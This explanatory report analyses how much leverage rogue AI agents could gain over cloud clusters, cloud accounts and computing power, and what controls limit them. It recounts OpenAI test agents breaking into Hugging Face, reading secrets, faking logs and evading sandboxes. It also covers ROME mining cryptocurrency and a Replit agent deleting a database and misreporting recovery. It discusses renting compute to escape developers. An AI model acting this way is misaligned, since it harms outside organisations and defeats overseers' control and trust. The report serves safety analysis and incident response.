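# Which automated infrastructures a rogue AI agent could take over, and how much leverage each would give

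## What it means for an AI agent to take control of an automated system

Computers now do much of an economy's routine work without a person approving each step. They start and stop rented servers, push updates to laptops, settle payments, match trades, place advertisements, open valves and book freight. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Because those actions are software commands, an agent can in principle operate any of these systems. Whether an agent might do so without anyone telling it to became a practical question in the summer of 2026. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each said models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. How much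 harm such an agent could do depends on which systems accept its commands and what those commands do.

### From a model to a command

A language model on its own produces only text. *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?* (Newport, 2026) explains that an agent also needs a harness, a control program that prompts the model repeatedly and gives it access to software tools. Suppose a company sets an agent to reduce its cloud bill. The harness gives the model the bill and a list of available commands. The model outputs one of those commands, such as an order to stop a particular server. The harness sends the order to the cloud platform, returns the platform's reply to the model, and repeats the cycle, perhaps for hours.

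The order travels through an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another without a person at a screen. The order includes a credential, such as a password, key or token, which the platform accepts as proof of who is giving the command. The platform checks that the credential is valid and that its holder may stop servers. It does not usually check whether stopping that server is a good idea, or whether a person, a script or an AI model wrote the order. Some systems, especially at banks, do screen for unusual patterns, but the basic process is the same whether the credential is used by an employee, a thief or an AI agent.

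An AI agent controls an automated system when it can issue commands at a control point and the system carries them out. A control point is a place where a software command can have a large effect. For example, a payment instruction can transfer a large sum, and one click in a device-management console can alter every laptop a company owns. Most commands do very little, and some, such as reading an account balance, change nothing. The agent doesn't need to lock out the system's owners to have control, but it loses control if someone withdraws its access.

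It is also a more useful unit than "the internet". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story about his warning published in Hürriyet Daily News, describes the scenario as attacks on power grids, water, transport and financial institutions. These systems have separate control points and very different safeguards, so an agent that reached one would not automatically reach another.

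### Permission, purchase and taken access

An agent may reach a control point simply because somebody put it there. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its announcement, CISA said that organisations are increasingly building agents into "mission-critical environments". The trade site ExecutiveGov, in its list of dangers from the guidance, puts privilege risks first, ahead of faults in design and behaviour. In such cases the agent has a genuine credential and doesn't need to break in, so the risk depends on how much more the credential allows than the task needs.

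An agent can also gain access as a paying customer. Cloud companies, advertising platforms, brokers and freight marketplaces all sell services through APIs to anyone who can open an account and pay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described one version in the Hürriyet Daily News story, in which an agent arranges to run on an outside provider's hardware and its developer can no longer switch it off. The main obstacles are the provider's identity checks and the need for money.

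An agent can also take access without authority, by using someone else's credential or exploiting a security flaw. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did this after starting with access that their developer, OpenAI, had given them, so a single episode can involve more than one route. The routes are still worth distinguishing because different people guard them. An employer decides what to delegate, a vendor decides whom to serve, and a security team keeps intruders out.

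One industry forecast suggests that the access AI agents are given deserves at least as much scrutiny as break-ins, which get most of the public attention. In 2026, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal breaches of company policy and the rest from malicious attacks, according to TechTarget. The figure combines employees' careless use of AI with "misguided AI behavior", so it doesn't show what share would come from agents acting on their own.

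### Whose action is it?

The same harmful command can come from an agent that a person is using as a tool, one that an attacker has tricked, or one that is acting without instructions from either. Only the third is a rogue agent, meaning one that takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take and that break the limits set for it.

An agent that works independently is not necessarily rogue. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) describes an attack on an Asia-Pacific government in which up to eight agents, running in parallel over four days, compromised 85 government accounts and reached more than 2,500 personnel records. The security firm Dream called it the first observed case of an end-to-end autonomous cyberattack on a government. But someone had built the system from two freely downloadable agent frameworks, and the intrusion appears to have been the assignment,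 so those agents were tools. In Furze's other example, an Australian man's personal AI assistant hacked his gym's website, and another customer lost a place on a waiting list. This case is harder to classify because whether the assistant was rogue depends on what its owner had asked for.

US agencies made the same distinction in October 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor a hostile source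 directed the action. Actions therefore count as instructed if they result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an order, or from a deliberately built-in backdoor. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) throughout, which CyberScoop notes is now the government's preferred term, but its definition of an SI agent covers any generative model with tools that acts autonomously towards a specified goal.

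A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident in that the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by the system or information targeted. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. The agencies state that a control incident need not involve hacking, and their examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical actuators, the motors and valves through which software moves equipment. The definition therefore covers payment systems and industrial plant as well as servers.

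This is more precise than the two-way split NIST had been working with. In a presentation on AI incident response, NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through "misuse or malfunction", and a bulletin of November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still groups misuse with malfunction and unintended actions. That puts an agent obeying a criminal in the same category as an agent that nobody directed. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone trying to work out what agents do unprompted, even though it makes no difference to a hospital that has lost its records.

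"Loss of control" is a broader and vaguer phrase. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses it for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, including cases where the system is unpredictable but does not seek power. A control incident can be much smaller, lasting ten minutes and ending when an engineer revokes a key.

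### The argument over "rogue"

Several commentators deny that any AI agent went rogue in 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It's not gone rogue," and said that it had a job to do and cheated. Newport argues that such a test is meant to measure whether agents can get around network restrictions and into servers, so the real failure was OpenAI's sloppy set-up. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said much the same to the Associated Press, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence.

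Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed, though less than the headlines might suggest. In Stokel-Walker's article, Hobbhahn says that "just solve this task" turned into something clearly unintended and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to solve it, but does not claim that the model had developed malicious goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reaches a similar conclusion. The company had first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

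Both sides largely agree on the facts, describing agents that pursued an assigned task too far. They disagree about whether assigning a goal amounts to authorising the means, and Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. Every agent has an assigned goal, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes "user-specified goals" in its definition of an agent. If an assigned goal were enough to clear an agent of going rogue, no agent could go rogue. The official definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether anybody directed the action. It does not include motive, which is presumably why Townsend (2026) could substitute one term for the other in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

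Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, raise a different and better concern. They argue that calling agents rogue encourages investigators to focus on a model's behaviour when they should be examining managers' decisions. By their count, roughly nine weeks passed between OpenAI's first sign of trouble and its shutdown of the experiments, and they see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. All of this can be true of an agent that is rogue in the narrow sense, because "uninstructed" describes only what the agent was told to do and doesn't clear anyone of responsibility.

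Some cases are still hard to classify. Furze reports that Anthropic told its models they had no internet access during certain tests, when in fact they did. The models compromised the systems of three real organisations, apparently treating them as part of the exercise, but they didn't defy any instruction. The official definition probably still covers this case, because it includes implicit limits and the agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error".

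### Leverage and how to estimate it

Leverage is the size of the real-world effect that control of a system gives. Four questions get at it.

Automated systems differ in how far the effects of a command reach. A command to one company's thermostat affects one building. In 2024, a single faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, because so many organisations depended on the same supplier.

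Automated systems differ in how quickly an agent that controls them could do harm. A trading program can do its damage before anyone notices, whereas a misdirected shipping container takes days to reach the wrong place, and somebody may notice before it arrives.

An effect's reversibility is how far, how quickly and at what cost people can undo it. For example, a bank may be able to recall a transfer, but a burnt-out motor has to be repaired or replaced.

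Some checks on an agent's control of a system depend on a person noticing a problem or giving approval. Others are hard limits, such as caps or automatic stops, that the system enforces no matter who gives the command. The difference matters most when events move too fast for people to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes accidental failures in which many agents interact too quickly for human oversight, competing for energy or financial liquidity until it runs out. It therefore proposes responses modelled on circuit breakers.

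The answers combine into a rough sum:

**net loss = min(r × T, H) − V**

Here *r* is the average rate of harm, *T* the time until the harm stops, *H* the most harm that any hard limit allows, and *V* the harm that people can reverse afterwards. In an invented example, an agent's payments lose a firm $2 million a minute and take 45 minutes to stop, so the firm loses $90 million. If the bank recovers $30 million, the net loss is $60 million. Stopping the payments after ten minutes would have limited the loss to $20 million before any recovery. A cap of $5 million a day on the account would have limited the day's loss to $5 million, even if nobody noticed until evening.

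The time *T* includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, acting, and then waiting for the effect to stop. The effect can continue after the agent is cut off, since machines disabled by a bad command stay disabled until someone repairs them. Much official advice is meant to shorten *T*. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to build ways of rapidly blocking or terminating an agent, and in December 2026 CISA pressed for quicker containment (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). The calculation has limits, because rates are seldom constant and a cap on one account does not restrict the whole system. Some harms also have no sensible price, and for a blackout it is better to count the customers affected and the hours without power.

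### What the evidence can and cannot carry over

Very little of the evidence for these quantities comes from rogue agents. According to TechTarget, humans were behind almost all cybersecurity incidents until a few years ago, and the best-documented agent cases of 2026 began in developers' own tests. Larger collections of incidents cover other problems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on 695 incidents with deployed agents, all of them failures that affected a person using or encountering the agent. Most recorded cases of a payment network or water plant receiving the wrong commands involve human attackers or faulty software.

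Much of that record also applies to AI agents. A valve opens when it receives a valid command, no matter who wrote it, so the physical and financial effects should be much the same. Hard limits constrain an agent as they would a thief, provided the agent cannot change them. The recovery times also apply, because rebuilding ten thousand laptops takes as long after an agent's mistake as after a vendor's.

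The history of human attacks is a fair guide to what an attacker can do with a control point, but it doesn't reliably predict which ones an AI agent would target, because agents don't share the attackers' motives. Criminals pick hospitals because hospitals pay ransoms. Aguirre, who takes the danger seriously, concedes in the Hürriyet Daily News story that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, and expects the motive to come from human adversaries using AI tools. An agent pursuing an assigned task targets whatever seems useful for that task, which in the Hugging Face case was a store of exam answers.

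Persistence is harder to judge. Faulty software repeats its error until someone removes it, but does not look for another method when blocked. Agents often do. In the hacking test, they frequently succeeded through a different weakness from the one supplied, according to its developers, whom Newport quotes. On the other hand, a human gang can vanish and regroup, while an agent has to run on somebody's hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of models popping up all over the world "completely unrealistic", since today's most capable ones need massive data centres and few sites could host them. This seriously limits the copying of the largest models, but it is less of an obstacle in Aguirre's scenario, where the agent rents space in an existing data centre.

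Human attackers also have helpers who open bank accounts, collect cash, answer the telephone in the right accent or drive the lorry away. An agent would have to hire such people, deceive them into helping or do without them. If a past theft depended on this kind of help, the sum stolen overstates what an agent could have stolen alone.

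## Cloud clusters: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had no human accomplices. They gained administrator access to server clusters behind the site, and then to a research cluster at OpenAI. An administrator of such a cluster can command every machine in it. The agents used this access mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would mark their test.

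### What a cluster administrator can do

A large online service may run on thousands of computers, too many for engineers to manage one at a time. Cluster-management software, the best-known being Kubernetes, treats the machines as a single pool. An engineer specifies what should be running, such as forty copies of a program that prepares previews of datasets. The software chooses machines for the copies, starts them and replaces any that crash. It also stores the passwords and keys, called secrets, that programs need to reach databases and other services.

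Most users of a cluster have narrow permissions. A team might be able to restart its own program but not see anyone else's. An administrator can start a program on any machine, stop other people's programs, read the secrets and change everyone's permissions. A program started with enough privileges can also take full control of the machine it runs on (root access). Someone with an administrator's credential can therefore control every machine in the cluster, and may be able to use the secrets to get into systems outside it. The software usually carries out these commands within seconds, without a second person's approval unless somebody has added that step.

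### A message board inside the tests

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the episode to training runs that spring. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. These kept many of the agents off the internet and, in most cases, were supposed to keep them apart from one another. The agents could still install software from an internal package store, which many of them shared. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents were also using the store to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator rights over the store.

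Late on 4 July, the agents generated so much activity that the store stopped working. Responders found signs of the break-in the next day, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC, and they had a new message board by the evening of 8 July.

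The main test was ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened on the new board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

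The agents also divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the group. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones, however long it ran. But the agents also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to pause and sometimes crashed their own machines.

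### From one server to several clusters

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents ran commands on one of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access across multiple clusters. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 production servers and gained root access on at least one. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform.

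The agents took about 17,600 actions in total, most of which Hugging Face said "went nowhere" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). These failures mattered little because the agents could replace a failed attempt almost at once. Once the attack began to work, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

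OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it did not stop it. A large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The remaining agents had found nothing useful for their tests and were focusing less on Hugging Face by the time it cut off their access on 13 July.

Agents then went further into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's intrusion-monitoring tool. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the package store. Stopping one group of agents therefore does not necessarily end an incident, because later agents can use the access it left behind.

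### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its security software uses a language model to sort through alerts, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the attack. The company then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days.

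When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not whose model it used. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

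OpenAI had seen parts of the problem for almost two months:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to test agents that were using the board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
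| 5 July | After the outage, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in | They rebuilt the store, and tests resumed two days later |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests that afternoon |

On 5 July the team blocked the known route and told the supplier about the flaw in the package store. This was a competent response to a software flaw, and it would probably have been enough if that were the only problem. But the agents looked for another route and found one within days. The responders needed to recognise that the agents were searching for ways out, but the people who had seen this in May were not the ones repairing the store in July.

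Even the final alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, came five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. That was enough time for the agents to read the 956 secrets, at 14:43, and for one of them to solve its assigned challenge, at 17:34.

Such signs look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's monitoring tool did raise alerts, and staff investigated them. The failure was in deciding what the alerts meant and who could order a halt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so more may emerge about those decisions.

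### What the agents were trying to achieve

The usual explanation is that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's technical report broadly supports this, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to turn to forbidden methods.

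But within hours of setting up the new board, according to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a correct flag would not be enough, because the scorer would check whether they had obtained it through the intended flaw. They therefore looked for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

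OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents continued attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, and that these attacks did not improve their scores. This motive is harder for a defender to anticipate than ordinary theft. Hugging Face could not have guessed that hundreds of agents would attack its servers because they were worried about a scoring rule that another company wasn't even enforcing.

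The details also bear on the dispute over whether these agents were rogue. Alan Woodward thought they had a job to do and cheated. In doing so, they broke an explicit limit as well as an implied one, because the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The transcripts contradict Forlini's suggestion in July, made before the agents' reasoning became public, that the agents may not even have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

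A few agents refused, including one that read about the break-in on the board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." These refusals suggest that the models' training against harmful behaviour still had some effect, but they did not protect Hugging Face, because about 700 other agents took part. When many agents work on the same problem, a limit that most of them respect can still fail if the rest share what they find.

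Training probably made the attack more likely. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for forbidden shortcuts, such as breaking into the place where a reference program was stored and copying the program. Agents also probed their surroundings more and more often over one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI treats this as one of several contributing factors and has not shown that removing it would have prevented the attack.

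### Wide access, narrow use

The agents did little lasting damage that anyone has found, despite their access. Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira said that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

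Access and leverage are therefore separate. The agents' commands could reach many machines and take effect quickly, but the agents mostly used them to copy credentials, code and test data. In the loss calculation, they had a lot of time but a very low average rate of harm. The largest known losses came from the clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials, while OpenAI rebuilt a cluster and delayed its research. The agents also copied some rows from private datasets to a public page, which is harder to repair than a stolen credential because anyone who saw the data can't be made to forget it.

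The damage stayed small largely because destroying things would not have helped the agents pass their test. Permission checks did stop some agents. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server but got no further. But neither company describes a hard limit that would have prevented agents with full administrator rights from causing destruction. An agent with a different task might have had a reason to use the same access destructively.

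An agent with a narrow aim can still have wide effects. The outage of 4 July came from the sheer volume of the agents' activity, and no agent is known to have been trying to cause it. Agents also placed altered software under a trusted name in OpenAI's package store so that it would run on one particular test machine. Other jobs could have picked it up too, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. In a store that served customers, a similar action might have spread well beyond the test.

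### How much of a warning it was

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In its technical report, it argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by how much one person can keep track of. Agents can share discoveries, combine weaknesses that look minor separately, and pursue many approaches at once. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, since the agents did all three against a live commercial service.

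Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) urges some humility about the impact. It notes that saboteurs attacked two electricity substations in Germany in the same period, and that one attack knocked out five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. The comparison fairly shows that the agents did far less harm than the saboteurs, but it is a poor guide to what the agents could have done, because they weren't trying to cause a disruption. The incident strongly supports OpenAI's warning about how agents can gain access, but it provides much less evidence about how they would use that access.

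OpenAI also described the attack as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, but incidents that came to light later suggest that the underlying behaviour was common in its tests and only the scale of the July attack was unusual. In September, researchers from the group Collusion found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were exchanging answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI responded that it was past time to set standards for when and how to disclose such incidents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases of unauthorised action online, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Most were apparently smaller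 than the Hugging Face intrusion.

The METR and Redwood review is the best outside evidence, but it covers only part of the episode. OpenAI set the dates, which excluded the later break-in to its own cluster. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. The reviewers needed the models because they had only six days on site to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it deliberately deceived them.

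The reviewers' broad counts are probably reliable. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Accounts of what an individual agent intended call for more caution. So does relying on logs, because about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions. All the fakes the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but more successful fakes would have been harder to find.

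### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI halted training for two weeks in late July, restricted access to the research model and began separating its test machines more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI studied this incident closely while improving its monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack.

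The tendency of OpenAI's models to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and control program used in ChatGPT. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often the released product would behave in the same way. The result also means that a model can be much less restrained in a developer's laboratory, where the newest models run, than when customers use it.

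The new protections failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was not allowed to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

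During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The company then moved this training to an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such gaps in a deliberate exercise is much better for a developer than learning of them from another company's incident report, but the results give little reason to trust any single barrier.

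In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. On 19 July, this would have shortened only the last step, because most of the five and a half hours passed before anyone gave the order. A second mechanism could save more time because it stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, without waiting for a person to interpret an alert. It could still fail, as the automatic shutdown did in September.

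## Cloud accounts and computing power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so OpenAI could stop them once it decided to. An agent with its own computers would be harder to stop. Computers are among the easier things for software to obtain, because cloud companies rent them to strangers through an API.

### How a customer rents a computer

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services rents out machines in its data centres and charges for the time customers use them. The customer's program sends a request to the provider's API for a number of machines of a given kind. The provider's software finds free capacity, starts the machines and adds the cost to the account whose credential came with the request. This usually takes a few minutes, and nobody at the provider has to do anything. The same API can delete machines, disks and databases, so a credential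 that allows renting often allows deleting too.

To open an account, a customer normally has to provide an email address, a telephone number and a payment card, which the provider confirms automatically. These checks show that the customer controls a phone and a card, but little about who the customer is. A full identity check, like those banks carry out, compares official documents with the person or company presenting them.

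New accounts come with quotas, which cap the number of machines of each type that a customer can run. The caps are often very low for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and customers have to ask for more. A quota is a hard limit, so it also limits the bill. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two Nvidia H100 GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour. At those prices, an account with a quota of eight H100s could spend at most about $770 a day on them. A budget is often weaker protection, because at many providers exceeding it only triggers a warning email.

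Providers also watch for abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. Thieves like mining because it turns stolen computing power into money without a buyer. Mining keeps processors very busy, but so does a lot of legitimate work. The operators of a cluster shared by many scientists set alerts for overloaded machines, but those machines were often running legitimate jobs. According to *The National Research Platform* (2025), the operators switched to a tool that records which programs are running and who started them.

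### Why computing power matters to an agent

An agent that takes over an advertising account gains a tool. An agent that takes over a cloud account may gain somewhere to run.

An agent's harness is small enough to run on almost any computer, but its model needs GPUs, and the strongest commercial models run only on machines that their developers or the developers' partners control. If an agent using one of these models moved its harness to a rented server, it would still have to send every request to the developer, who could refuse to answer. To escape the developer's control, it would need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and hardware to run them on.

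Developers guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and some of these are now cheap to run. Air and colleagues used one called Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single older GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. John Thickstun objects that today's most capable models need massive data centres. This hardly applies to a model this small, but it does mean that an agent that escaped this way would probably be less capable than the best models still under their developers' control.

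### ROME: an agent that put its GPUs to another use

The best-known case of an agent taking computing power for an unassigned purpose involved ROME, a coding agent trained by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident in a few paragraphs.

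Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

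In one instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This type of connection can let an outsider get in past a firewall. The team also found that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

This looks like a control incident by the official definition, but the paper doesn't explain what goal the actions served. It calls them "instrumental side effects" of training, yet a coding agent has no obvious use for cryptocurrency. The published account is also consistent with the agent having installed software with a hidden miner. In that case, an outsider would be partly responsible, and the incident would be much weaker evidence of what agents do unprompted.

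The team analysed the logs statistically but published categories of unsafe behaviour rather than counts. Its account of the incident doesn't give the number of episodes or GPUs, the duration, the amount mined or the cost. It also doesn't identify who controlled the outside address or where any coins went. So nobody outside the team can calculate the loss. As a hypothetical example, diverting a hundred GPUs at $1 to $2 an hour each for a day would cost $2,400 to $4,800. Mining on that scale would be little more than a nuisance to a large company. The outside connection was potentially more serious, because the harm would depend on who used it.

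Retellings have made the incident sound more dramatic. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* also says the agent started a "side hustle". Nothing in the paper suggests that ROME freed itself by copying itself elsewhere or leaving Alibaba's servers. "Secretly" has slightly more basis, since the paper describes the GPUs as "quietly" diverted, but the paper offers no evidence that the agent tried to hide anything.

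The first sign of the mining came from the cloud platform's firewall, which sat outside the agent's environment. The training measurements had revealed nothing. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers whether a different safeguard would have worked, in which an operator promises that an agent will contact only certain addresses and software checks the agent's tool records against the promise. It concludes that the check could have flagged the connection if the agent had opened it through a tool that recorded the destination. Otherwise the check, which relies on those records, would have missed the connection, and it would probably have missed the mining too.

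After the incident, the team wrote training examples in which an ordinary task contains a security trap and the agent chooses the safe option. According to Axios, the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

### Damage by an agent with permission

ROME used machines that the team had given it. An agent with permission to use a company's live systems can do more immediate harm, even while pursuing an ordinary goal.

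In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

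The agent had been told to change nothing, but its credential still allowed it to delete the database. Replit's remedy is better than a more strongly worded instruction because it changes what the agent can do. The agent's leverage was limited to one customer's application, but the deletion was fast and needed no one's approval. The deletion was reversible, and without a usable backup the same command would have done far more damage.

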